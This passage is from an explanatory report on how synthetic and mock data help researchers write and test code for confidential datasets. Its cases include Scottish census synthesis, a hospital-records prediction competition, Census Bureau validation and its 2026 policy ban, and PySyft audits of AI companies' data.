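| 30–39 | 68 | 31 | 53 |
| 40–49 | 71 | 31 | 68 |
| 70–79 | 29 | 31 | 44 |

The decision trees came within half a percentage point of the census in every age group. They took under ten minutes on a laptop, compared with two to three hours for regression.

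Separate sampling is by far the least accurate of the three methods, but it may be the least likely to mislead. It would produce about 25,000 married children under ten, and nobody who noticed them would use the file to study marriage. The regression file looks believable, so a researcher could easily conclude from it that about half of people in their thirties were married (the true figure was over two thirds) and plan a study around that mistake. For the second purpose, a moderately realistic file can therefore be worse than an obviously unrealistic one.

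Custodians can look for such faults by making the same table from the real and the synthetic data. If cell $i$ of the table contains $y_i$ real people and $s_i$ synthetic ones, Raab and colleagues calculate

$$\sum_i \frac{(s_i - y_i)^2}{(s_i + y_i)/2}.$$

If the synthetic data is good, the result should be close to the number of cells minus one. For age by marital status, the result was 0.94 times this value with decision trees and 821 times this value with regression and the rule.

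The trees did much worse on some other tables. For occupation by parish, the result was 27 times what it should have been. Generating occupation first instead of near the end raised this ratio to 125, while splitting the data by occupation and generating each part separately lowered it to about 1. A synthetic file can therefore be accurate for one pair of columns and badly wrong for another, and a researcher who has only that file cannot tell which pairs are accurate.

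Columns with hundreds of categories are also hard to synthesise. The most detailed occupation code in the census has 711 values, too many to model with the computers available. The suggested workaround is to generate a broad occupation group first, and then pick a detailed code at random from the real codes in that group. A researcher can use the result to practise regrouping the codes, but not to study how detailed occupation relates to anything else.

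### Synthetic extracts from the Scottish Longitudinal Study

Raab and colleagues wrote these guidelines for the staff of the Scottish Longitudinal Study, which links a sample of people across censuses and to records of births, deaths, marriages and migration. Approved researchers work with an extract in a secure facility and can ask for a synthetic version to use elsewhere. When they have written their code, they run it on the real extract during a visit, or staff run it for them.

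Most researchers ask for synthetic data when they receive their first extract, before anyone has cleaned it. This synthetic version has missing values, so researchers can write the code that handles them. Once that code has run on the real extract, staff can make a second synthetic version from the cleaned data for researchers to use in developing the analysis.

This arrangement lets researchers practise preparing and cleaning data, which usually takes longer than any other part of a project. Tidy dummy data offers no such practice. The second synthetic file reflects what the cleaning code did to the real records, so researchers don't have to guess what the data looks like after cleaning, as they would with a single file.

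Staff must make a new synthetic file for each project, often quickly. The guidelines suggest asking researchers which outcomes matter most, so that staff can take the most care over those. The file can therefore be accurate for the researcher's main tables without being accurate for everything.

The study's staff also take precautions because the synthetic data is fairly realistic. A decision tree can narrow a group down to a few people, and a synthetic record drawn from that group may match a real person on age, parish and occupation. Staff therefore delete any record that is unique in the synthetic file and matches a unique record in the real one. They also add random noise to numbers that could identify someone. Researchers must sign an agreement to keep the file confidential and destroy it when the project ends.

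One protection is that the study includes people born on certain dates, which only a few core staff know. So someone who thinks they recognise a neighbour in the data cannot be sure that the neighbour is in the study.

### Four checks before release

Low-fidelity data can also harm people, even when no record matches a real person's. Suppose a synthetic health file contains a 52-year-old vet in a small town, with a diagnosis of HIV. If the town has one vet of about that age, readers may believe that vet has HIV. The diagnosis was drawn at random, but it could harm the vet as seriously as if it were true.

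Raab and colleagues found that low-fidelity files often have a higher proportion of apparently identifying records than the real data. Random combinations produce many people who are one of a kind. Most of them match no real person, and the rate of true matches was lower than in high-fidelity files made from the same data. They propose that custodians carry out four checks before releasing a file:

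1. **Labelling:** The file name, the documentation and the column names should all make clear that the data is synthetic, for example by starting each column name with `synth_`.
2. **Disclosure:** The custodian should look for values and combinations that could point to a real person, and then round numbers, merge rare categories or delete records.
3. **Structure:** Column names, category labels and the presence of missing values should match the real data.
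4. **Documentation:** The custodian should list the remaining differences and state which relationships the synthetic data preserves.

The first two checks work against the third. A script that uses `synth_income` will stop with an error on real data, where the column is called `income`, but that is easy to fix. Merged categories are more troublesome. If the synthetic file puts all rare countries of birth under "other", a script that handles "other" correctly may silently drop people from Malta and Fiji in the real run. The fourth check warns researchers about such differences, but only if they read the documentation.

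Raab and colleagues note that a small synthetic file can reduce disclosure risk and makes it obvious that the data is not the original. But as the diabetes example showed, a very small file leaves much of the code untested. For low-fidelity data with good labels and no rare values, a few thousand rows seem better than ten.

Even a file made only from published descriptions carries some privacy risk. If the description of an income column includes the highest income in the data, that figure may point to one very rich person. Custodians can avoid this by publishing a rounded or capped maximum.

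### Whether to publish synthetic data widely

Van Kesteren, who heads the data science team at the Dutch social science infrastructure ODISSEI, thinks researchers have put too much effort into making synthetic data more realistic. Better methods can improve the trade-off between fidelity and privacy but cannot remove it. He would rather see many more organisations publish low-fidelity files, which are safe enough for anyone to download.

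With synthetic data, researchers could check whether a dataset can answer their question before they spend months applying for it. They could tell the custodian exactly which columns they need, so the custodian could withhold the rest. If a published study used confidential data, readers could at least run its code.

Researchers would still need the real data for their results, although the main appeal of synthetic data was that it might replace the real data. Van Kesteren argues that it could never do so in general, because nobody can build a file that gives the right answer to every question researchers might think of. Many linear models are exceptions, because they depend only on the averages, variances and correlations of the columns and on the number of records. A custodian can protect those figures and generate data that reproduces them. But such a file would be useless for studying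 outliers or curved relationships.

This is a good argument where custodians are willing to run other people's code. Otherwise, a low-fidelity file is useful for little besides teaching.

Custodians have reasons to hesitate before releasing synthetic data. A national statistical agency might worry that the public will mistake the file for real data and publish analyses of it. Lawyers have to approve the release, and staff have to learn how to make the data. A small research group also lacks the in-house data scientists and privacy experts of the large projects that produced the best-known examples, such as the synthetic version of the Netherlands Cancer Registry, and the US Census Bureau's high-fidelity files.

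Synthetic data can also come too late in a project to be worth the effort. Chalstrey advised against making it for a Welsh project on patients with several diseases, because the project was already well advanced and safe synthetic data is hard to produce. He suggested publishing a small random dataset with the code instead.

### A competition on hidden hospital records

The EHR (electronic health records) DREAM Challenge tested these ideas. DREAM Challenges are open competitions in biomedical research. Without seeing the patients' records, teams had to write programs that predict which patients will die within 180 days of their last visit to the University of Washington's hospitals and clinics. Bergquist (2021), in *Ensuring patient privacy and accuracy of analytical methods to support evidence-based healthcare*, describes the competition and an earlier pilot.

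In the pilot, one graduate student without access to the records wrote three prediction models. The student tested them on SynPUF, a public file of synthetic US Medicare claims, and submitted each as a container, a package containing a program and all the software it needs. The university's servers trained the models on the real records of 956,212 patients and tested them on another 336,548.

The measure of accuracy was the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A model that used only age, gender and race scored 0.693. Adding five common chronic diseases raised the score to 0.861, and a model with the 1,000 most common codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs scored 0.921.

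Several submissions failed before the student got these results. Bergquist attributes the failures to differences between the synthetic and real data in column names, data types and the medical codes available. Each time, a member of staff had to read the error log, remove anything sensitive and send the rest to the student. The student also had trouble estimating how much memory and time the models would need, and did not know the hospital's terms for some variables.

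These failures were all structural, so more realistic relationships between the columns would not have prevented any of them. The third of the four checks might have caught most of them.

For the main competition, from September 2019 to February 2020, the organisers therefore filled the SynPUF tables with randomly chosen codes that occurred more than 100 times in the hospital records, and adjusted the size to 1,264,000 patients. Teams also received a dictionary of common codes. Every submission first ran on the synthetic data in the cloud, and teams could see the full error logs because these contained nothing private. If the program worked, the university trained and tested it on the real records and sent back only its scores.

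The new synthetic data had the right codes but was not otherwise very realistic. About 0.5% of its patients died within 180 days, compared with 0.75% to 1.3% in the real datasets. In their early plan for the EHR DREAM Challenge, the organisers said the synthetic phase would also give teams a preliminary ranking. With randomly chosen codes, that ranking would have been a poor guide to how models would do on real patients.

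The competition attracted 345 registered participants, who formed 25 teams and made 132 successful submissions. The 132 excludes failed submissions, so it cannot show how well the new synthetic data prevented errors. Fifteen teams had valid models in the final round, which tested the models on patients who visited in 2019. The table shows five of the fifteen.

| Team | Score on earlier patients | Score on 2019 patients | Score after the organisers re-divided the data |
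|---|---|---|---|
| UW-biostat | 0.972 | 0.947 | 0.964 |
| IvanBrugere | 0.968 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| AI4Life | 0.979 | 0.831 | 0.971 |
| moore | 0.955 | 0.771 | 0.947 |
| tgaudelet | 0.904 | 0.807 | 0.158 |

The winning score of 0.947 shows that people can build an accurate model for data they have never seen, using synthetic data with few realistic relationships. This worked because their programs learned the relationships from the real records after submission. The teams also received scores for up to nine successful submissions before the final round, so they could see which ideas worked. A researcher who has to choose a statistical model by hand and gets only one run would need more realistic synthetic data or a better description of the real data.

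Fourteen of the fifteen models scored above 0.9 on the earlier patients, but only three did on the 2019 patients. One likely reason is that the final round left a six-month gap between the training data and the test patients, during which the records changed. For example, the share of first-time visitors, for whom AI4Life's model was less accurate, rose from 13.8% to 19.7%. When the organisers re-divided the data to close the gap, that model's performance recovered almost completely.

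The winners, from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, had prepared for this by giving more weight to recent patients in training and checking their model on the most recent 15%. The synthetic data contained no information about how the hospital's records were changing, so the team had to know already that medical records tend to change over time.

The hospital records also contained errors. About 3,400 patients in one of the training sets were supposedly 100 or older, and Bergquist considers the data for that age group questionable. Age was the most important factor in most of the models. Sampling the real age column would have revealed these implausible ages with little risk to anyone, provided the custodian grouped the highest ages together.

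*A Model-to-data Approach for Building Accurate Machine Learning Algorithms on EHR Data* (Yan, 2022) describes a later competition that used the same approach to predict COVID-19 outcomes.

The strangest result in the table is tgaudelet's last score, 0.158. A model that had learned nothing would score about 0.5, so this one generally gave higher risk scores to patients who survived than to those who died. Reversing its predictions would have produced a respectable 0.842. The cause may have been a swapped label in the training or the output, though Bergquist does not discuss it. The team's program ran to completion on both the synthetic data and the real records, so the organisers could detect the fault only by comparing its predictions with which patients had died.

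## The US Census Bureau: synthetic files checked against confidential ones

A researcher who has only a synthetic file cannot tell which of its relationships also hold in the real records. For two of its datasets, the US Census Bureau offers a check it calls validation. Researchers develop their analysis on a synthetic file, bureau staff run the same code on the confidential file, and the researchers receive the results after staff check them for privacy risks.

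Stanley and Totty (2024), two bureau employees, also measured how well one of the synthetic files performs without validation. In *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?*, they ran hundreds of analyses on the synthetic and confidential versions and compared the results.

### The two files

The Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) asks American households about their work, income and benefits. The bureau linked nine rounds of the survey, which began between 1984 and 2008, to tax and social security records. The resulting Gold Standard File covers about 783,000 people. For most of them, it contains both the earnings they told the interviewer and the earnings their employer reported to the government.

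The bureau considers this file too revealing to publish, so it offers researchers the SIPP Synthetic Beta, which replaces every value with an artificial one. The first version dates from 2003 and the latest from 2018. According to the Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data*, staff tested whether anyone could link an artificial record to a real person and judged the probability negligible.

The Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database does the same for workplaces. The confidential original covers all US business establishments with paid employees. NISS, a statistics institute that helped build the synthetic version, calls getting access to the original "nontrivial". The synthetic version contains each establishment's employment, payroll, industry, and the years it opened and closed. The Census Bureau's *Analytic Validity* warns that relationships in this file may not match the real ones, because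 checking them all has not been feasible.

### How the bureau makes a synthetic person

For the SIPP Synthetic Beta, a program generates the variables one at a time using regression, one of the two methods that Raab and colleagues tried on the Scottish census. It fits each model to the confidential file, then enters the values already generated for an artificial person into the model to draw the next one. This keeps each record consistent, so if the program has set a person's age to 25, it draws earnings that suit that age.

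For each variable, staff choose the type of model, any limits on the values and which earlier variables to use as predictors. If they leave a predictor out, its relationship with the new variable may disappear. The bureau withholds many of these details because they could help someone reconstruct real records, so researchers often can't look up whether the file preserves the relationship they want to study.

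The program also synthesises which values are missing. In the months that Stanley and Totty checked, the share of people with missing survey earnings differed between the synthetic and confidential files by at most 0.41 percentage points. Researchers can therefore use the synthetic file to test code for handling missing values realistically.

The bureau repeats the whole process to produce four synthetic files. Researchers run their analysis on each file and average the four estimates. If the estimates differ a lot, the result depends heavily on the random draws, and researchers have to report a wider margin of error.

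### From error-free code to released results

Validation of a study based on the SIPP Synthetic Beta works as follows:

1. The researcher sends the bureau a short description of the project and a list of variables. The bureau checks only that the file contains what the project needs, and usually decides within five business days.
2. The researcher downloads the four files and writes code in SAS or Stata, two statistics programs.
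3. When the code runs without errors on the synthetic files, the researcher asks for validation and fills in a memo describing the output. The bureau processes uploads twice a month.
4. Staff run the code on the confidential file. If it stops with an error, they return it for correction.
5. Staff check that the results don't reveal anything about an individual, and email them to the researcher.

Validation is free and can take as little as seven business days if the results are simple and the code is clean, but the bureau does not guarantee a time. Because the bureau limits how much output each project can have validated, it advises researchers to submit only their final results. It also strongly urges them not to publish anything from the synthetic file without validation.

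In a companion chapter, *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, Stanley and Totty suggest that this limit could make data dredging harder. It restricts what researchers can try on the confidential file, and OpenSAFELY's documentation describes no comparable limit on repeated runs. But unlike random dummy data, the SIPP Synthetic Beta contains results worth dredging for, so a researcher could try twenty models on it and submit only the most promising one. The synthetic file is based on data from the same people as the confidential file, so it may reproduce some of the same chance patterns, and a result that arose by chance could survive validation.

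### Verification servers and interval overlap

Stanley and Totty also discuss a verification server, which would show researchers only a measure of how well the synthetic and confidential results agree, not the confidential result itself. A good score would suggest that the synthetic result is reliable enough to use, while a poor score would suggest that the researcher should request validation.

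As with validation, a researcher using verification would have to submit clean code and wait, and each score would reveal a little about the confidential data. If the server reported perfect agreement, for example, the researcher would know the confidential result.

One possible score is the overlap between confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. Suppose the confidential interval has length $L_c$, the synthetic one has length $L_s$, and they share a stretch of length $I$. The overlap is the average of the shared length divided by each interval's length:

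$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{I}{L_c} + \frac{I}{L_s}\right).$$

Identical intervals score 1 and intervals that don't touch score 0. If the confidential interval runs from 0.10 to 0.30 and the synthetic one from 0.20 to 0.60, they share the stretch from 0.20 to 0.30. This is half of the confidential interval and a quarter of the synthetic one, so the overlap is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.10}{0.20} + \frac{0.10}{0.40}\right) = 0.375.$$

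Dividing by both lengths lowers the score of a synthetic interval that is too wide to be useful. An interval from −5 to 5 would contain the whole confidential interval but score only 0.51. However, two intervals of equal length that overlap by half their length score 0.5, so the researcher couldn't tell from the score alone whether the synthetic interval was too wide or in the wrong place.

### Running the same analyses on both files

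Stanley and Totty calculated more than 500 statistics on each file. Some were descriptive, such as average earnings by education, and others came from regressions, including replications of published studies. Almost all involved earnings, and most of the regressions tested well-known relationships, such as the pay gap between men and women.

For each statistic, they divided the difference between the synthetic and confidential results by the confidential result. The median error was 8% for descriptive statistics and 24% for regressions. The table shows some of the regression results.

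| Analysis | Confidential file | Synthetic file |
|---|---|---|
| Extra earnings with a college degree, compared with not finishing high school | 141% | 206% |
| Extra earnings with an advanced degree, same comparison | 328% | 453% |
| Gain from a year of schooling, simple regression | 11–13% | 13–16% |
| Gain from a year of schooling, estimated from quarter of birth | 22% | 11–13%, not significant |
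| Gain from a year of schooling, comparing each person with themselves over time | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Effect of being eligible for the Vietnam draft on later earnings | −11.4% | −11.7% |
| Effect of a higher minimum wage on teenagers' wages | Positive | None found |

**Medians matched more closely than means.** Median earnings were almost the same in both files, while mean earnings were slightly higher in the synthetic one. The difference was largest among highly educated people. Stanley and Totty attribute this to outliers. People with extreme values are often the easiest to identify, so the synthetic file is likely to change those values. If the highest earner among 1,000 people makes \$10 million instead of \$5 million, the mean rises by \$5,000 and the median does not change.

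**Synthetic results were least accurate when the analysis used outside data.** Stanley and Totty tested whether teenagers' wages rise with the minimum wage. Neither file contained the minimum wage, so they added each state's to both. The confidential file showed that teenagers' wages rise with it, while the synthetic file showed no effect. If a state raised its minimum wage in 1998 and teenagers there started earning 5% more, a model built without minimum wage data would be unlikely to reproduce the increase in that state and year. Across all the analyses with outside data, the synthetic results bore almost no relation to the confidential ones.

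A researcher would get no warning of this, because the code that joins the two tables runs equally well on both files. That code would pass its test even though the result was meaningless.

**Comparisons of the same person over time also did badly.** Economists often compare people with themselves in other years to remove the effects of lasting differences, such as ability. The bureau's models predicted each person's yearly earnings rather than changes in those earnings.

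A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose earnings vary between people with a standard deviation of \$30,000, and a typical person's earnings change from year to year with a standard deviation of \$3,000. If synthesis adds an independent random error of \$5,000 to each year's figure, the spread between people barely rises:

$$\sqrt{30{,}000^2 + 5{,}000^2} \approx 30{,}400.$$

A year-to-year change contains the errors from both years, so its spread more than doubles:

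$$\sqrt{3{,}000^2 + 2 \times 5{,}000^2} \approx 7{,}700.$$

In the synthetic file, the average person's earnings varied about twice as much over time as in the confidential file. Most of the effects that Stanley and Totty estimated from changes in the same person over time were closer to zero in the synthetic file. In one set of ten estimates of the gain from schooling, all were positive and significant in the confidential file, but only one was in the synthetic file.

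The makers of the synthetic business database chose to model yearly changes instead. Stanley and Totty think the same choice might have helped here. But a model designed to get changes right may do less well on something else, so it would not necessarily have been better for everyone.

The draft lottery result is an exception. The synthetic and confidential files agree on it almost perfectly, even though it also compares men with themselves over time and depends on their exact dates of birth. Stanley and Totty find this encouraging but do not explain it.

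**One well-known method failed on the synthetic file because a predictor was missing.** People who stay in school longer might have earned more anyway, so economists have tried to use quarter of birth to isolate the effect of schooling on earnings. American children born early in the year historically started school at an older age, so they could legally drop out after less schooling. The method works only if quarter of birth affects earnings solely through schooling. But the bureau's model for education didn't use the date of birth from the administrative records, so the synthetic file lacked the relationship between quarter of birth and schooling that the method needs.

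In a given month, the share of people with positive survey earnings usually differed by about one percentage point between the synthetic and confidential files. Over a full year, the share was 75% in the synthetic file and 68% in the confidential one. Stanley and Totty suspect that adding up the months caused the larger gap. If someone was out of work all year but the synthetic file gives them pay in just one month, they count as having earned something that year.

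### How often the conclusion was the same

A researcher who plans to request validation may only need the synthetic file to show whether an effect exists and in which direction, rather than to give an accurate estimate. Stanley and Totty compared 94 regression results on these two points, treating a result as statistically significant if chance alone would be unlikely to produce it.

| Synthetic result, compared with the confidential one | Number |
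|---|---|
| Same sign, same significance | 56 |
| Same sign, no longer significant | 18 |
| Opposite sign, no longer significant | 13 |
| Opposite sign, significant in neither file | 3 |
| Opposite sign, significant only in the synthetic file | 2 |
| Opposite sign, significant in both files | 2 |

The sign was the same in 74 cases (79%). The statistical conclusion was the same in 59 cases (63%), including the three where neither file showed a significant effect.

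The synthetic file missed effects much more often than it produced false ones. In 31 cases, a result was significant in the confidential file but not in the synthetic one. In four cases, the synthetic file showed a significant effect that was absent from the confidential file or had the opposite sign there. Researchers who drop every idea that fails on the synthetic file will therefore miss real effects.

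The confidence intervals agreed less well. The synthetic interval overlapped the confidential one in 52% of cases and contained the confidential estimate in 35%. On average, it covered 33% of the confidential interval, although it was about twice as wide. The averaged measure defined above would probably be even lower, because it penalises the extra width.

The intervals are wider partly because they account for the randomness of the synthetic draws. They do not account for a relationship that the models left out, and analysing more synthetic files would not restore that relationship. The intervals were still narrow because the samples were large, so two fairly similar estimates could have intervals that did not overlap.

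### How far the figures apply to other files

Stanley and Totty stress that these figures describe one early synthetic file made by one method. They point out that decision trees can now produce more accurate data with less work, as Raab and colleagues found with the Scottish census. Stanley and Totty also treat the confidential file as the truth, although surveys and tax records contain errors. For these reasons, they regard their results as a lower bound on the accuracy of future synthetic data.

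That may be right for similar analyses, but a researcher with an unusual question should not rely on it. Stanley and Totty mostly tested familiar relationships involving earnings, and someone designing a synthetic file is more likely to preserve those than an interaction nobody has studied.

The overall figures also depend on which analyses are included. Without one study of disability benefits, the median error for regressions falls from 24% to 12%. In that study, the confidential file showed a steep drop in the chance of having any earnings once a disability began, while the synthetic file showed a gradual decline.

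A newer bureau project has had better results. In *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey*, Freiman, Totty and Dajani used decision trees to synthesize the bureau's large annual survey of households. They tested about 1,700 regression-type statistics. Almost 300 could not be calculated from the survey's existing public file, in which the bureau has blurred or altered some of the real answers. For the rest, the synthetic data led to the same statistical conclusion as the internal data 90% of the time, compared with 94% for the public file.

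By this measure, the synthetic data was only slightly worse than the existing public file, which researchers already use to publish findings without validation. That comparison is more informative than Stanley and Totty's 63%. The 90% is not directly comparable with their figure because the surveys and analyses differ.

Freiman and colleagues also tested whether the better accuracy reduced privacy. They identified households that an intruder with access to the internal data could match to a named person. They then made two synthetic files, one from real records that included these households and one from real records that left them out. In each of three states, the share of these households with a similar synthetic record in the same state differed between the two files by at most 1.1 percentage points. An intruder who found a similar record would therefore learn little about whether the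 household had taken part in the survey.

### The break that was missing from the synthetic file

In *Gender Identity and Relative Income within Households* (2015), the economists Marianne Bertrand, Emir Kamenica and Jessica Pan studied how much of a couple's income the wife earns. They found that the number of couples drops sharply where the wife starts to earn more than her husband, and took this as a sign that people are less likely to form such couples.

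Surveys alone could not settle the matter, because some couples might misreport who earns more. The economists looked for the same drop in administrative records, starting with the SIPP Synthetic Beta. Stanley and Totty recount that the drop was missing from this synthetic file. It appeared when the bureau ran the analysis on the confidential file.

Stanley and Totty later plotted both versions. The synthetic file had more couples in which the wife earned less than half of the couple's total, but the number of couples changed smoothly around the halfway point.

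A regression model would have trouble reproducing a sudden break like this. Suppose a couple earns \$100,000 in total and the wife earns \$49,900 of it. Shifting \$200 of the husband's earnings to her would move them to the other side of the line. A model that misses either person's earnings by a few thousand dollars will put some such couples on the wrong side. Stanley and Totty think the bureau would have had to build the break into its models, but it could have done that only if it had already known about the break.

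The economists' analysis had no bug and was suitable for the confidential data; only the synthetic file gave the wrong answer. If the bureau had published that file without offering validation, the economists might have concluded that the pattern came from misreporting in surveys. Without the synthetic file, they would have had to find a slower and more expensive way to use US administrative records, or do without them.

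### The cost in staff time

Bureau staff vetted each researcher's code by hand, ran it and reviewed the output. Stanley and Totty, who used to support this service, report that the code often broke because the researcher had left out a file it needed or had used a different version of the software. The Bureau's *Validating Results* warns users of the business database that limited resources can cause long delays.

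Containers like those in the EHR DREAM Challenge would prevent many of the software failures. Stanley and Totty suggest using them, along with automatic checks of the code.

Reviewing the output is harder to automate. Habib, Pires and colleagues, in *Automated Synthetic Data Validation*, describe a prototype from the bureau and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The researcher uploads the results and fills in a form that identifies each number, the group it describes and how many people are in that group. The program then applies four rules:

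- **Amount of output:** The researcher must not request too many numbers, either in total or relative to the number of people.
- **Rounding:** Every figure must follow the bureau's rounding rules.
- **Population:** Each area must be larger than the smallest congressional district. Otherwise the bureau has to add noise or withhold figures.
- **Group size:** No figure may describe too few people, even indirectly. If a group has six members and the researcher reports that four are men, a reader can work out that at most two are women. With a minimum of three, the bureau would have to withhold the number of men as well.

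The program reports which rules the output seems to break and shows the counts behind each finding. A staff member still makes the decision. The form saves staff time partly by giving researchers more to do, and the checks are reliable only if researchers enter accurate information. Habib and colleagues note that staff may want to verify the group sizes.

They also experimented with adding random noise to the confidential results. The program would run the researcher's analysis on the real data and on many synthetic copies, and use the spread of the synthetic results to help decide how much noise to add. It would also estimate how much the real result would change if one person were removed or counted twice. A result that depended heavily on one person should get more noise, and the average of a large group should get very little.

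Automation would matter most for a widely used survey. According to *Disclosure Avoidance Protections for the American Community Survey* (2022), the Census Bureau was looking into a fully synthetic public file with a validation service, which could eventually replace the existing public file. IPUMS, a University of Minnesota project that supplies census data to researchers, objected that validation on that scale would probably be unworkable, that researchers would no longer be able to explore the real data, and that synthetic data would probably lose the relationships between members of a household.

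Freiman and colleagues partly address the last objection. Their method generates a few important characteristics of household members together, such as the ages of a couple and their children. It generates the remaining variables separately for each person, so a study of how one partner's education affects the other's career might still be unreliable.

### Access in 2026

In June 2026, the US government banned this approach for new Census Bureau products. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) applies to everything the bureau publishes as a statistical product. The bureau may protect people's privacy only by publishing less detail (such as age ranges instead of ages) or, as a last resort, by withholding figures. It may no longer use "noise infusion" (random changes to the data). In August, the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance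 Policy* (2026) confirmed that the ban includes synthetic data.

The order does not affect products the bureau has already published. The bureau's explanation mentions neither of the two synthetic files, but both came out years earlier, so researchers can presumably keep using them. In its instructions for the SIPP Synthetic Beta, last revised in July 2025, the bureau still invites applications and validation requests.

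New versions appear to be ruled out. The administrative records behind the SIPP Synthetic Beta end in 2014, so the file will become less useful every year. The plan for a synthetic American Community Survey file also seems to be over, at least as a public release. The bureau says it is researching methods for that survey that comply with the order, and expects to finish the transition by 2029.

The bureau presents the order as a way to make statistics more accurate and trustworthy. Stanley and Totty's results support the concern about accuracy if people publish findings straight from a synthetic file. But validated results come from the confidential data, so the synthetic file's errors don't carry over. Banning new synthetic files would take away the means of developing the code without making validated results more accurate.

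The Association of Public Data Users opposes the order. Its *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) argues that the order will lead to less privacy, less usable data or both, especially for rural areas and small communities. People who need the missing detail would have to apply to work in a secure facility, which costs money and is not feasible for many local governments.

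Researchers in these facilities have more freedom than the bureau itself. They can still protect their results with noise if they state that their views are their own. The bureau has not said whether the same exception covers results that its staff produce through validation, so it is unclear whether the bureau could use the noise method that Habib and colleagues tested.

The bureau also has not said whether the ban covers dummy data. Dummy data does not alter anyone's answers, so the bureau might be able to offer some for testing code. Researchers could then check whether their code runs, but they would lose the early evidence about results that made the SIPP Synthetic Beta useful.

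## PySyft: mock data in outside audits of AI companies

When outsiders audit a company's AI with PySyft, the company usually makes the mock data, and the auditors have to trust that it matches the private data. The company might have a reason to mislead them, since they are looking for faults in its product, whereas OpenSAFELY and the Census Bureau have no obvious reason to mislead the researchers who use their stand-in data.

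OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft, has tried the software with several companies and governments. Of the four audits described here, only the one at the video platform Dailymotion led to a published finding about a company's product. The other three mainly tested whether the procedure works.

### The procedure

OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* gives a worked example, in which an outsider audits a log of GPT-2's responses to users:

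1. The company sets up a PySyft server and uploads the private log together with a mock log. The mock log has the same size, columns and data types, but its values are made up.
2. The auditor creates an account, downloads the mock log and writes Python code that rates how toxic each response is.
3. When the code works on the mock log, the auditor submits it and asks to run it on the private one.
4. The company reads the code. It can ask for changes, refuse the request or run the code on the private log.
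5. The company looks at the result and releases it to the auditor.

This procedure is close to OpenSAFELY's, but the company under audit decides which questions to allow, and in this example it sees the answer before the auditor does. The example also has no public log like OpenSAFELY's, so readers of an audit could not find out which questions the company had turned down.

One line of the auditor's code shows how a silent error could get through:

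`results_as_strings = [str(res) for res in data["result"]]`

The line converts every response to text, so a response missing from the log becomes the word "nan", which the toxicity classifier rates like any other response. Suppose the recorded responses have an average toxicity of 0.20 and the classifier gives "nan" a score near zero. If a tenth of the responses are missing, the average drops to about 0.18. An auditor whose mock log had no blanks would have no reason to expect the drop.

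The auditor relies on the company to supply an accurate mock log and a genuine private one. OpenMined acknowledges that in the simplest of its five proposed setups, the auditor has to trust that the company has not faked or swapped the private data. The more elaborate setups add ways to verify this.

A mock log can mislead an auditor even if the company is honest. Suppose a video platform's log has a column that marks videos promoted by staff, and the employee who makes the mock log leaves it out. The auditor will not know the column exists and so will not ask about it. Auditors could guard against this by first asking to run a short script that compares the columns, categories and share of blanks in the real and mock logs. The result would reveal little, so an honest company should have few objections.

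### Whether Dailymotion promotes suggestive videos

In 2019, a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Governments and technology companies responded with the Christchurch Call, a commitment to tackle extremist content online. In 2022, the Call's leaders launched a project to let outside researchers study recommendation algorithms. OpenMined installed PySyft at Dailymotion and LinkedIn for this project.

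*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the Dailymotion audit. The private dataset linked each video's ID, title and tags to a measure of how strongly Dailymotion's algorithm recommended it. Dailymotion gave the researchers mock data to help them write their code. The researchers proposed to study whether the algorithm favours videos with a high "suggestiveness" score, and submitted their code with an explanation of the method. After Dailymotion approved the submission, the researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

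A broken script could have produced the same finding. If the code had matched suggestiveness scores to the wrong videos, the scores would have appeared unrelated to the recommendations. As with OpenSAFELY's dummy data, a test run would have revealed this error only if the researchers had built a known relationship into the mock data. Beers and Toner do not mention such a check or give the size of the estimated relationship.

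The researchers' results also contained some random noise. OpenMined's *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, published on a UK government website, explains that PySyft enforced differential privacy. This is a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person. Suppose $D$ and $D'$ are two versions of a dataset that differ only in one person's records. A method $M$ for producing results satisfies the limit if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

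$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including a person's records can make any result at most about 11% more likely. Each query can reveal more, so the data owner limits the total with a "privacy budget". The simplest method adds up the $\varepsilon$ values, so a budget of 1 allows ten queries at 0.1 each.

This gives auditors another reason to test on mock data. These tests use none of the budget, because the code does not touch anyone's records. On the private data, a query with a silent error uses as much of the budget as a correct one, and an auditor who discovers the mistake later may not have enough left to rerun the query.

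Four outside researchers used PySyft at the two companies. The first gathered descriptive statistics from both datasets, and the other three used these statistics to plan their projects. The later researchers therefore did not rely on mock data alone to learn what the private data looked like.

Beers and Toner work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenMined thanks the centre for early funding and support in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, so Beers and Toner's account is not fully independent.

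### Searching training data for dangerous biology

An AI company might also let outsiders check its model's training data. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, hosted a private training dataset of more than 200,000 documents for a demonstration with OpenMined. An outside evaluator searched the dataset for information about biological agents.

The project used fairly harmless biological agents in place of dangerous ones: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which usually causes mild illness in adults. Most of the documents were ordinary web text. The UK AI Safety Institute added a non-public set with a lot of material about the three agents, so that the evaluator had something to find.

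The evaluator received mock data with the same structure as the real documents, wrote a keyword search and tested it. The search used a standard score called TF-IDF, which is high when a word is common in one document but rare in the whole collection. In its basic form, the score of word $t$ in document $d$ is

$$\text{tf}(t, d) \times \log \frac{N}{n_t},$$

where $\text{tf}(t, d)$ is how often the word occurs in the document, $N$ is the number of documents and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word.

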